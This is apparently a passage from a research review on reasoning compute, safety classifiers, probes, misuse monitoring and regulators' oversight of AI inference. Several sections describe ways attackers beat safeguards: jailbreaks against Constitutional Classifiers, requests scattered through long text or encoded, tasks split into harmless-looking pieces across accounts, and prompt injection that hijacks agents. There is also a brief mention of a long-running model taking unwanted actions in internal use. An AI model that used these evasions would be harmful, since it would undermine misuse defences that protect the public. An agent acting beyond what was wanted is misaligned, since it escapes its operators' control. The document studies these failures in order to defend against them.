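Whether more reasoning makes answers safer depends most on the type of task. With more reasoning, both OpenAI's models and the open-weight ones resisted prompt injection better, but they often handled harmful requests no better. Because this difference appears within the same models, differences in training or in who can read the reasoning can't account for it. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it helps much less when the rule is vague or when the answer depends on facts about the user that the request doesn't contain.

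Using the same models and budgets, Wu and colleagues found that results improved with more compute when they judged final answers and worsened when they judged the reasoning. A provider that hides the reasoning can mostly rely on the result for final answers, except when the model takes actions as it reasons. Whether the reasoning is hidden explains this conflict, but not why final answers to harmful requests stayed equally safe or why longer reasoning made Opus 4 worse at counting.

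Training probably matters too, though the evidence is less consistent. *REFLECTOR* (2026) reports that several reasoning models built on the same Llama model were good at mathematics but still highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra compute adds the most protection to models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain this. Training might therefore explain why o1 got better at resisting known jailbreaks while open models did not improve on harmful requests, but the two tests also used different prompts.

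Safety training isn't always necessary, because open models got better at resisting prompt injection when their instructions stated the rule. It also isn't always enough, because Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including some with extra safety training, and found that longer reasoning made little difference to how the group handled harmful requests. In all the successful cases, the model knew a clear rule, either from training or from its instructions.

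### Which requests should get more reasoning

Extra reasoning is most justified for an agent that reads emails, web pages or other text that an attacker could have written. The user's instructions give the agent a clear standard for rejecting other commands. The provider should still check each action before it happens, because longer reasoning also gives the agent more opportunities to misuse a tool.

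Some evidence supports using extra reasoning when a harmful purpose is spread through a long document, or when someone uses a known jailbreak to disguise a request that the rules clearly forbid. A plain request for something forbidden needs little reasoning, since most models already refuse it.

The evidence doesn't support using extra reasoning on the technician's question, or on other questions where the danger depends on the person, because reasoning more about the words can't reveal who is asking.

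None of these experiments measures both how many more attacks a model refuses when it reasons longer and how much more useful its remaining answers become to an attacker. Extra compute adds a lot of capability for cyberattacks, so a small rise in refusals might not make up for the extra help to attackers. A provider can avoid this problem by having a safety classifier or a separate run of the model decide whether to answer, and giving the answer itself a fixed compute budget.

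## Tests of how well a single request can be rated for risk

A separate safety classifier has to rate requests accurately to decide which ones should be answered, and it usually has a fraction of a second to do so. The best published systems now detect requests for help with weapons while using little compute and refusing few harmless users. They make many more mistakes in areas such as cybersecurity, where harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. Some of the information that determines a request's risk also isn't in the request.

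### Four ways to produce a score

An input classifier scores a request before the model answers, so a provider can use the score to choose a model or a reasoning budget. The classifier is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples.

An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that predicts after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if the prediction passes a threshold. By then the provider has chosen the model and spent some of the compute.

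A probe is a small formula that computes a score from the model's internal activity instead of the text. Its inputs are some of the thousands of numbers the model computes for every token at each layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. Some probes can stop an answer while the model is writing it, and others only monitor it. *Undercurrent* (2026) builds this distinction into its software for running probes.

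Finally, a reasoning model can check a request against a written policy included in its prompt. The provider can change the rules by editing the policy, without collecting new examples or retraining the model. This is usually the slowest method.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may ask for, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what they may not, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of requests and answers in each category. Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, then trains the classifiers on the full set.

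Sharma and colleagues ran two main tests, on different versions of the system. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. About 183 people actively took part, working for more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it.

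The second test used a smaller, improved classifier for chemical weapons and a large set of automated jailbreaks. The classifier cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The compute used for answering rose by 23.7%. The human attackers never faced this version, so the 3,000 hours of resistance and the low refusal rate are results for different systems. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

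Most of the protection came from the input classifier, which reads the request. On a sample of prompts from the human attackers, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. This is encouraging for compute allocation, which needs a risk score early. In the human test, a software error also let some attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

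### A cheaper successor

Later testers found two ways around this design: scattering a harmful request through a long harmless text, and having the model answer in a code that looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore introduces an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. Disguises also make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. Two of these methods lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

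The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
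| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

If the first design adds about 24% to the compute used for answering, as in the 2025 test, the last design adds less than 1%. Only part of the saving comes from checking less traffic, since a more efficient classifier accounted for a threefold saving in the third design. In the last design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier.

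There is weaker evidence that the newest design is also harder to beat. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have found three or four, but the difference could be luck. Still, it seems safe to conclude that Anthropic cut the compute without making the system much easier to attack.

Probes also help reduce correlated errors, which limit what a cascade can achieve. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a separate classifier blocked more attacks than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so the laboratory technician from the earlier example might trigger the second check fairly often.

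### Cybersecurity is harder

Harmless and harmful requests look more alike in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers search for the same flaws. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given instructions for spotting attacks. Both judged only the input.

| Type of request | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
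| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short, direct attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A security professional was about ten times as likely as an ordinary programmer to mistakenly trigger the probe, and nearly 50 times as likely to mistakenly trigger Flash. Neither method was better on every measure. A cascade of the two cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower overall error, although the error bars overlap.

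The length of a request also affects how well it can be rated. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed a few harmful ones. The probe in the table, which uses the highest-scoring short passage instead, missed 3%.

A newer probe did much better on long agent tasks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of agent sessions, each a single request, action or explanation. They set the thresholds for the probe and a monitor based on Kimi K3 so that each flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, while the Kimi K3 monitor, which used far more compute, detected 72.7%.

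This comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe learned from labels produced by the same automated process that set the test's correct answers, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The test also excluded any piece that the labelling process couldn't settle, and those are probably the ambiguous ones a provider most needs help with.

The probe had less of an advantage in other tests. On isolated requests, it detected 78.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 75.5% and wrongly flagged 2.9%. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. So a probe that works well over a whole session may be no better than a language model at judging a single request.

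Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had beaten the underlying model's safeguards. When attacks flagged by the probe were counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and someone who could test attacks against it would probably succeed more often. Scores used to select a model are vulnerable to similar attacks, and researchers have shown that people can manipulate model-selection systems by rewording requests.

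### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that classify text using a policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the models they are based on, with GPT-5 and with Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI classifier. The last two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

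| Model | Correct on every policy at once | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the models' accuracy on individual policies, because a model gets credit only if it matches the correct label for every policy in the prompt. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score about 48% if its errors were independent.

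Training for the task helped much more than model size. It added 14 points to the larger model's score on the internal test. The larger safeguard model beat the smaller one by less than three points on that test and did no better on the public sets. OpenAI's classification tables don't separate results for low, medium and high reasoning effort, so they don't show whether a provider would get better risk scores by letting the checker reason for longer.

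OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than a model that reasons from a written policy, and that reasoning takes enough time and compute to make running it on everything difficult. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes shows the user the answer before the check finishes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens and notes that each additional policy in the prompt makes the model slightly less accurate.

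*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that safety models that reason significantly outperform ones that only classify. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but the two probably concern different kinds of classifier. The paper compares its model with general-purpose classifiers such as Llama Guard 3, whereas OpenAI is describing classifiers trained extensively on the exact task. Reasoning is therefore most useful for a new policy or an unusual kind of harm, before anyone has collected thousands of examples.

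### How long a rating takes

Researchers have measured latency on different hardware, so their figures are only roughly comparable. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that separate classifiers with seven to nine billion parameters take 50 to 90 milliseconds, and that a probe that shares the model's computation adds about 4 milliseconds.

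Safety models that write out their reasoning take about ten times as long as models that don't reason. A model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) sets out why a prompt might be safe and why it might be unsafe, then weighs the two. It took 664 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 67 for a model that didn't reason. Some newer models avoid most of the delay by reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that one such model took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a model that writes out its reasoning, and was slightly more accurate on requests.

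Some requests take much longer to rate than the average. The filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 milliseconds on average, but at least 326 for the slowest 1% of requests. Heavy traffic also adds delay. With 64 people using the model at once, Alfano and colleagues' probe raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds and cut output by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five chips instead of four.

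Any of these checks could run alongside a model that takes a second to produce its first word, and the user wouldn't notice a delay. But if the score determines which model answers or how long it reasons, the provider has to wait for the score or risk starting the wrong computation. An allocation rule therefore leaves less time for checking than a rule that only decides whether to show the answer.

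### What one request leaves out

The technician's question about droplets doesn't reveal why the technician is asking, and many cybersecurity requests don't reveal their purpose either. Under the labels that Alfano and colleagues used, stealing passwords is always harmful and writing a security patch is always harmless, but scanning a network is harmful only if the purpose is an attack. In one of their test sessions, a user told an agent to overwrite a billing database, calling it routine clean-up. The probe flagged the request, but Kimi K3 didn't. It was labelled harmful, though an administrator retiring the system could have sent almost the same message.

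A request doesn't establish who the user is either. Anyone can claim to be a biosafety officer. Accepting such claims would make a classifier easy to fool, but ignoring them all would lead it to refuse real biosafety officers. The provider can confirm who the user is only with information from outside the text, such as a verified account.

A single request may also show only part of a task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and help with interview questions, as millions of honest applicants do. In an experiment on difficult biology questions, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but it answered 48% of the innocuous-looking pieces that a weaker model had split them into. On its own, the weaker model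 did little better than chance, but it got about half of the original questions right by combining GPT-5's answers.

The harm lies in the combination of the pieces, so better classifiers can't fix this problem by reading each piece more carefully. Each piece would still score low, and a provider that gives full compute to every low-scoring request would give it to all of them.

### Monitoring a whole conversation

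The simplest remedy is to score a conversation or agent task as a whole. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In some, a user divided a harmful goal into innocent steps, and in others, instructions in a web page or email hijacked the agent.

Monitors that judged the agent's latest action scored a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time for divided tasks and 99% of the time for hijacked agents. Monitors that looked for harmful content in the incoming text did so only 52% of the time for hijacked agents, little better than guessing.

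Timing was a bigger problem. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Every monitor did poorly on divided tasks by this measure. In one transcript, the agent sends a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a user who had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the theft. A provider that used these monitors to decide when to reduce compute during a task would often do so too early or too late.

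Providers have also begun to monitor entire tasks to check the model's own behaviour rather than the user's. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes adding such monitoring after a long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use.

### Monitoring across accounts

Monitoring one user's history only works if the user keeps to one account, and an attacker can open several. Brown and colleagues tested the system mentioned earlier, which groups similar requests from different accounts. They split cyberattacks into parts, hid the parts in harmless traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

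| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped in both cases, but the error rates are far too high for a large service. At the lower ratio of harmful traffic, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations in a stream with 272 harmful ones. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks.

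The system saves compute by comparing a new request with a summary of each group instead of every earlier conversation. The work for each request is roughly

one ordinary check + (numbers in a summary × number of groups) + an occasional review by a language model

With 10,000 groups and 1,000 numbers in each summary, the middle term is about ten million multiplications. A classifier with eight billion parameters uses over a thousand times as many operations to read a single token, so grouping adds almost no compute. The language model's reviews use more compute, but few requests trigger one.

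Stored data grows in proportion to the number of groups. At four bytes per number, the summaries in this example would take only 40 megabytes. Each group also keeps earlier suspicious conversations as evidence. These need more space and are much more sensitive, because they contain other customers' text.

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack the system for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The attackers learned to rename files and change their vocabulary so that related requests landed in different groups, so the researchers had the system search several nearby groups. Old ambiguous conversations also stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The system unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks as well, because attackers tended to reuse variations of the same prompt across accounts.

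Grouping can show that requests are related, but not that one person sent them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the same group of requests could come from a team of attackers pooling their answers or from several unconnected users. Ten students with the same assignment would also send similar questions from ten accounts.

### What accuracy means when harm is rare

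Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic does, which makes some measures misleading. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the test requests are harmful, 94% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 86%, slightly better than the models in OpenAI's table. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 3%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues don't use F1 and report how much harmful traffic a monitor catches when it may flag no more than a fixed share of harmless traffic.

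How well a classifier appears to detect harmful prompts also depends on which harmless prompts it is tested against. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* tested ShieldGemma, an open classifier, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones merely sounded dangerous. Not every classifier has such a large drop, since WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of harmful prompts in every comparison.

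When harmful requests are rare, a monitor needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, and such a low rate is hard to confirm. Suppose one coding session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 93% of those while wrongly flagging 0.56% of the others. In a million sessions, it would catch 93 harmful ones and flag about 5,600 harmless ones. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about 93 harmless sessions, or 0.009% of them. GLM-5.3 Flash, another language model that Alfano and colleagues tested, flagged none of the 3,217 harmless sessions with its threshold set in the same way, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.12%. By the same statistical method, showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 38,000 harmless sessions with no flags.

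Testers can get enough harmless requests from live traffic to test a risk rating, but they can't tell from it how many harmful requests got through. Because harmful requests are rare, Google's researchers gave the rate of wrongly flagged ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks when they set the threshold for their probes.

Rules that scale compute with risk also need scores that match the actual probability of harm. These tests measure how well scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and scores can do that while greatly overstating the probability of harm. Alfano and colleagues, for instance, gave harmful and harmless examples equal weight in training. If a score of 0.9 from a probe trained this way meant a 90% chance of harm in a balanced sample, it would mean a chance of about 0.09% in traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful. A provider can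 correct for this only by estimating what share of its users' requests are harmful, including those it has never detected.

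## Feasibility studies of monitoring by regulators and cloud companies

Regulators and cloud companies have much less information than a model provider, which can read every request and still not know how many harmful ones it misses. A company that rents out chips can usually tell how much computing a customer did, but not what it was for. It could therefore cap a customer's total compute, but it couldn't enforce a budget that depends on the risk of each request. To enforce such a budget, an outsider would need the model provider's records and a way to check them.

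### What each company can see

Compute providers collect a lot of data to bill customers and keep machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what these providers record, based partly on interviews with six of them. The table compares these records with what a model provider sees.

| Information | Compute provider | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and internet address | Yes | Yes |
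| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes | For its own service |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | If it runs the data centre |
| Which model is running | Usually not | Yes |
| Tokens used by each request | No | Yes |
| Text of requests and answers | No | Yes |

A customer can fake a name or an internet address, but Heim and colleagues think it is very difficult to falsify how many chips ran for how long.

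Those totals give little information about single tasks, though. Running a model with 100 billion parameters, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could process at most about 430 billion tokens a day. A cyberattack that used 100 million tokens, the largest budget in the network tests described earlier, would take up about 0.02% of that capacity, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in demand.

Some cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, also run platforms where customers call ready-made models, including other companies' models. These platforms handle tokens and text, as a model provider does. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their proposal, but say the same methods could help if governments wanted to regulate them.

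### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments already make banks identify their customers, keep records and block illegal transfers. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to do something similar for advanced AI, in four roles. As securers, they would help protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would store data on who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace an incident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether customers use the chips the way they say they do. As enforcers, they would slow down or cut off customers who broke the rules.

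The proposal is mainly about training. A large training run in 2024 would probably have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy with little internet traffic, so a compute provider could recognise one without reading any data. In one experiment, software that used this kind of information told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the experimenters ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

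Even a perfect version of this software would show only that a customer was running inference. A hospital and an attacker running the same model would leave similar traces. This limit is also a problem for Caputo's idea that cloud companies should report any use of inference compute above the amount used to train the model. A company that only rents out chips usually doesn't know which model a customer is running, so it can't determine the threshold.

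Enforcement would be just as coarse. Heim and colleagues suggest that a compute provider could reduce a suspicious customer's resources during an investigation, which is a form of withholding. But if the customer is a business that serves a model to a million people, all of them would get slower answers because of one user. Blocking a particular model would be more precise, but a compute provider can't do that today without looking at the customer's code or data.

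### Why small customers are harder to check

Few customers need enough chips to train a leading model, so a compute provider can feasibly investigate each one. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from "enhanced due diligence" in banking, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a high-risk customer and find out who really owns the business.

If such a check cost $10,000, it would add 0.01% to the cost of a $100 million training run. A 100-million-token attempt at the network attack cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, so the check would cost more than 100 times as much as the attempt. Checking only a card and a phone number would be affordable, but those are the details customers can most easily fake.

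Inference is also easier than training to split among compute providers, because the machines in a training run have to keep exchanging results, while separate inference requests can run independently. Heim and colleagues expect some AI developers to divide their compute use to avoid reporting, much as money launderers break large transfers into small ones to stay below banks' reporting limits. They recommend standard reports that regulators can combine across providers. This would help with a customer who used the same name everywhere, but not with one who used a different name at each provider.

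Past rules on customer checks have also focused on training. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to report the names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses of foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have required this report for customers who only ran such models.

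### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

If compute providers see too little, a regulator could use the systems that model providers already run. Ansari rates twenty such mechanisms in his September 2026 paper. Six monitor what a model does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict what users or models can do. He bases the ratings on academic papers and on documents that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published by May 2026.

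His readiness scale has four levels. Fifteen mechanisms are "currently deployable", which means a major company already sells or uses the underlying technology. Two are "near-term", or about two to three years away. Two "require R&D", which he expects to take five to ten years, and one, measuring the energy used by each request, is "speculative". A regulator may not be able to rely on a mechanism even if it has the top rating. For example, companies built token counters for billing, and a company that wanted to deceive a regulator could report false numbers.

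Ansari therefore also rates each mechanism against different kinds of adversary. The table shows the five mechanisms that matter most for allocating compute. He considers all five deployable now. A highly capable user might be an intelligence service or a sophisticated criminal network. A state-level operator runs the model itself.

| Mechanism | Low-capability user | Medium-capability user | High-capability user | State-level operator |
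|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Counting reasoning and cached tokens | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Adequate | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Filtering outputs | Adequate | Partial | Partial | Inadequate |

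Four of the 20 mechanisms don't apply to users. Of the other 16, 13 are adequate against low-capability users, six against medium-capability users and three against high-capability users.

Only three methods remain adequate against the most capable users: the two kinds of token counting, and signing an agent's tool calls so that any change to them can be detected. None of these stops a request. A provider could know exactly how much compute a skilled attacker was using and still be unable to identify the attacker or reliably limit their total use.

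No mechanism is adequate against a state-level operator, because almost all depend on the operator's cooperation. A government that runs a model on its own chips can switch off the filters and falsify the token counts. Ansari rates three mechanisms as partly effective even here, and one of them is rate limits. Ansari argues that the operator would still need a commercial platform to reach a large scale. That rating seems too high for a state with its own data centres.

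These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Nobody else checked his ratings of how well the mechanisms work against adversaries, which matter more here. Some of those ratings are hard to explain. For example, he rates token counting as partly effective against a moderately capable dishonest operator but inadequate against a less capable one. He also searched the companies' documents for keywords instead of reading them in full. The fall from 13 to three is large enough to be informative, but the exact numbers could easily change with another rater.

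Ansari considers token counts and rate limits main tools for national regulation and for cloud platforms, so they would probably be most useful to a regulator in a single country. He gives them only a supporting role in international agreements, where governments would have to rely on each national regulator to apply them.

### Combining two warning signs before reading logs

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider three ways for cloud companies to look for misuse: checking customers, monitoring content and monitoring patterns of compute use. They doubt any of the three would work well alone. Critics have called customer checks incompatible with privacy rules. Content monitoring might be too expensive, or unlawful, at the scale required. Compute monitoring could work for tasks that are dangerous and compute-intensive, such as searching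 code for security flaws, but only if those tasks use enough compute to stand out.

They suggest combining the methods. If a classifier detected possibly dangerous content and the same customer's compute use jumped, the cloud company could inspect the relevant logs, unless the activity fitted the known, legitimate work of a verified customer. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to using compute and risk together, but the company would treat compute use as evidence of risk, not allocate compute by risk.

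Whether combining the two signals helps depends on how often harmless customers trigger both. Suppose 100 of a million tasks are attacks, and a classifier flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless tasks. Compute use jumps in half of the attacks and 5% of the harmless tasks.

| When the company reads logs | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
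| Classifier flag alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, if they are unrelated | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| Both signals, if half of the classifier's false alarms also involve a jump | 45 | 5,000 | 0.9% |

In the second row, the company reads far fewer innocent customers' logs but misses half of the attacks that the classifier flagged. In the third row, it misses the same attacks, and its flags are no more accurate than the classifier's alone. The third row may be closer to reality in cybersecurity, where professional testers both write about attacks and run long searches for flaws. The exemption for verified customers is therefore essential, because it would remove many of these testers from the count.

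As with Aguirre's caps, the threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. Attacks that need only a short answer would never cause a jump.

Goemans and colleagues list several hurdles. Laws and contracts protect customers' data, and monitoring content adds substantial overhead. Cloud companies would have to coordinate with one another, presumably because an attacker could otherwise spread work among them. When customers rent chips and run their own models, the cloud company would also need better technology for checking content it can't read. Goemans and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied in depth whether such monitoring is feasible.

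### Privacy and records that no longer exist

Ansari compares monitoring people's requests with surveillance of communications. He says it is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce rules.

In the United States, whether the government can legally require compute providers to monitor customers probably depends on what it asks for. Lu argues that it could require them to report objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used. But Lu says that making providers open encrypted customer data could be an unconstitutional search, and that making them write decryption tools could violate their freedom of speech. By this reasoning, a cap on total compute would be much easier to defend in court than a rule that made a cloud company find out what each request was for. Lu's argument is about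 companies that store data they can't read, though, so it doesn't settle what a government could demand from a model provider that already has the text.

A more immediate problem is that contracts can limit what providers keep. According to Ansari, OpenAI normally keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, but also offers zero data retention. If a provider deletes a request as soon as it has answered, a regulator cannot inspect it later. The provider could still run a classifier while the request was in memory and keep only the score and the token count. A regulator could then see that a request with a high score got little compute, but not whether the score was accurate.

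Providers can change these terms. Google's cloud platform logs requests and answers for 60 days for some powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of what records the model's developer keeps. A regulator could make logging a condition of access to the strongest models and allow zero retention for weaker ones. That would burden hospitals and law firms most, since they often have the best reasons to want their data deleted.

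### Proving what a provider ran

If a law required providers to use more compute for checking risky requests, a regulator would want proof that the provider had run the promised classifier and hadn't secretly used one that needs less compute. The provider's own token counts can't prove that.

Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a chip that even the owner of the data centre can't read. The chip can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it ran. The technology makes it harder for cloud companies to monitor content, but an attestation could let a provider prove to a regulator which program it ran without showing anyone the customer's text.

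Amazon, Google and Nvidia already sell the underlying technology, but none of the four companies Ansari studied offers this kind of proof to customers who call its main models. He rates such proof as near-term and says the obstacle is companies' product decisions. Two stronger methods need more research. One attaches a certificate to every answer, linking it to the request and the exact model. The other, a zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model or the request. Generating such a proof for the largest models adds far too much compute and delay to be commercially viable.

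An attestation could show that the right classifier ran, but not that the classifier's score was right. It would also cover only the computing inside the sealed part of the chip, so a model provider could handle some requests properly there and answer others elsewhere with no checks. A regulator could look for these unchecked requests by comparing the attested work with the compute provider's record of chip hours. The comparison would be rough, because chips spend much of their time below full speed, and it would be of little use if the same company owned both the model and the data centre.

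### Models that run outside any provider's service

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a model provider. Nobody then counts the tokens or scores the requests, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing. Ansari distinguishes safeguards inside the model, which retraining can remove, from those outside it, such as a separate classifier or an account limit. Outside safeguards can survive retraining if the model runs on someone else's platform, but they are lost if it runs on the user's own computer.

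If the user rents chips, the compute provider is the only outsider who can see any of the user's activity. Heim and colleagues would deliberately ignore most such customers, because they want regulators to focus on the largest workloads and avoid burdening everyone else. A person who runs an open-weight model on a few rented chips would look like thousands of other small customers.

Distributed inference makes even the location of a computation unclear. Networks such as Petals and Bittensor can split one request among machines in different places. Ansari thinks this weakens almost any rule that depends on where a computation happens, because there may be no single country that hosts enough of it to act. Even on commercial services, location records are weak evidence, because they usually show which region accepted a request, not which chip processed it.

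For these cases, Ansari would fall back on controls built into the chips. These controls, like the built-in meters Aguirre proposes, could limit total compute but couldn't distinguish risky requests from safe ones.

### Surveillance and misuse prevention

Leicht argues in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that the shift towards inference compute makes monitoring more useful and more dangerous for the same reason. If the best answers need a huge amount of compute, a criminal can't get them from a model on a laptop and has to buy them from one of a few companies with large clusters. Those companies have strong safeguards and good commercial reasons to keep criminals out. But a government would then need to watch only those companies to see what everyone was asking the most capable models, and could justify doing so because it might prevent some misuse.

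Leicht, who wrote the essay before OpenAI released its o3 model, expected this situation to be temporary, because capable models would spread to smaller operators as costs fell and the monitoring would catch fewer criminals. He thought the government would probably keep its new powers even then, and go on using them against ordinary customers who had stayed with the large companies. He also saw a risk that legislators would assume misuse was under control and write broad exemptions for open models into laws that would still be in force when those models became dangerous.

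His prediction about costs has held up fairly well. In the network tests, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less to run than Claude Opus 4.6, but it didn't get as far. A criminal who wants the most capable system therefore still has to go through a large company, so monitoring those companies still has some value. A law giving a regulator access to request logs could expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it, which would make them check whether the most dangerous uses still went through the monitored companies.

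## Deployed systems that answer risky requests with a weaker model

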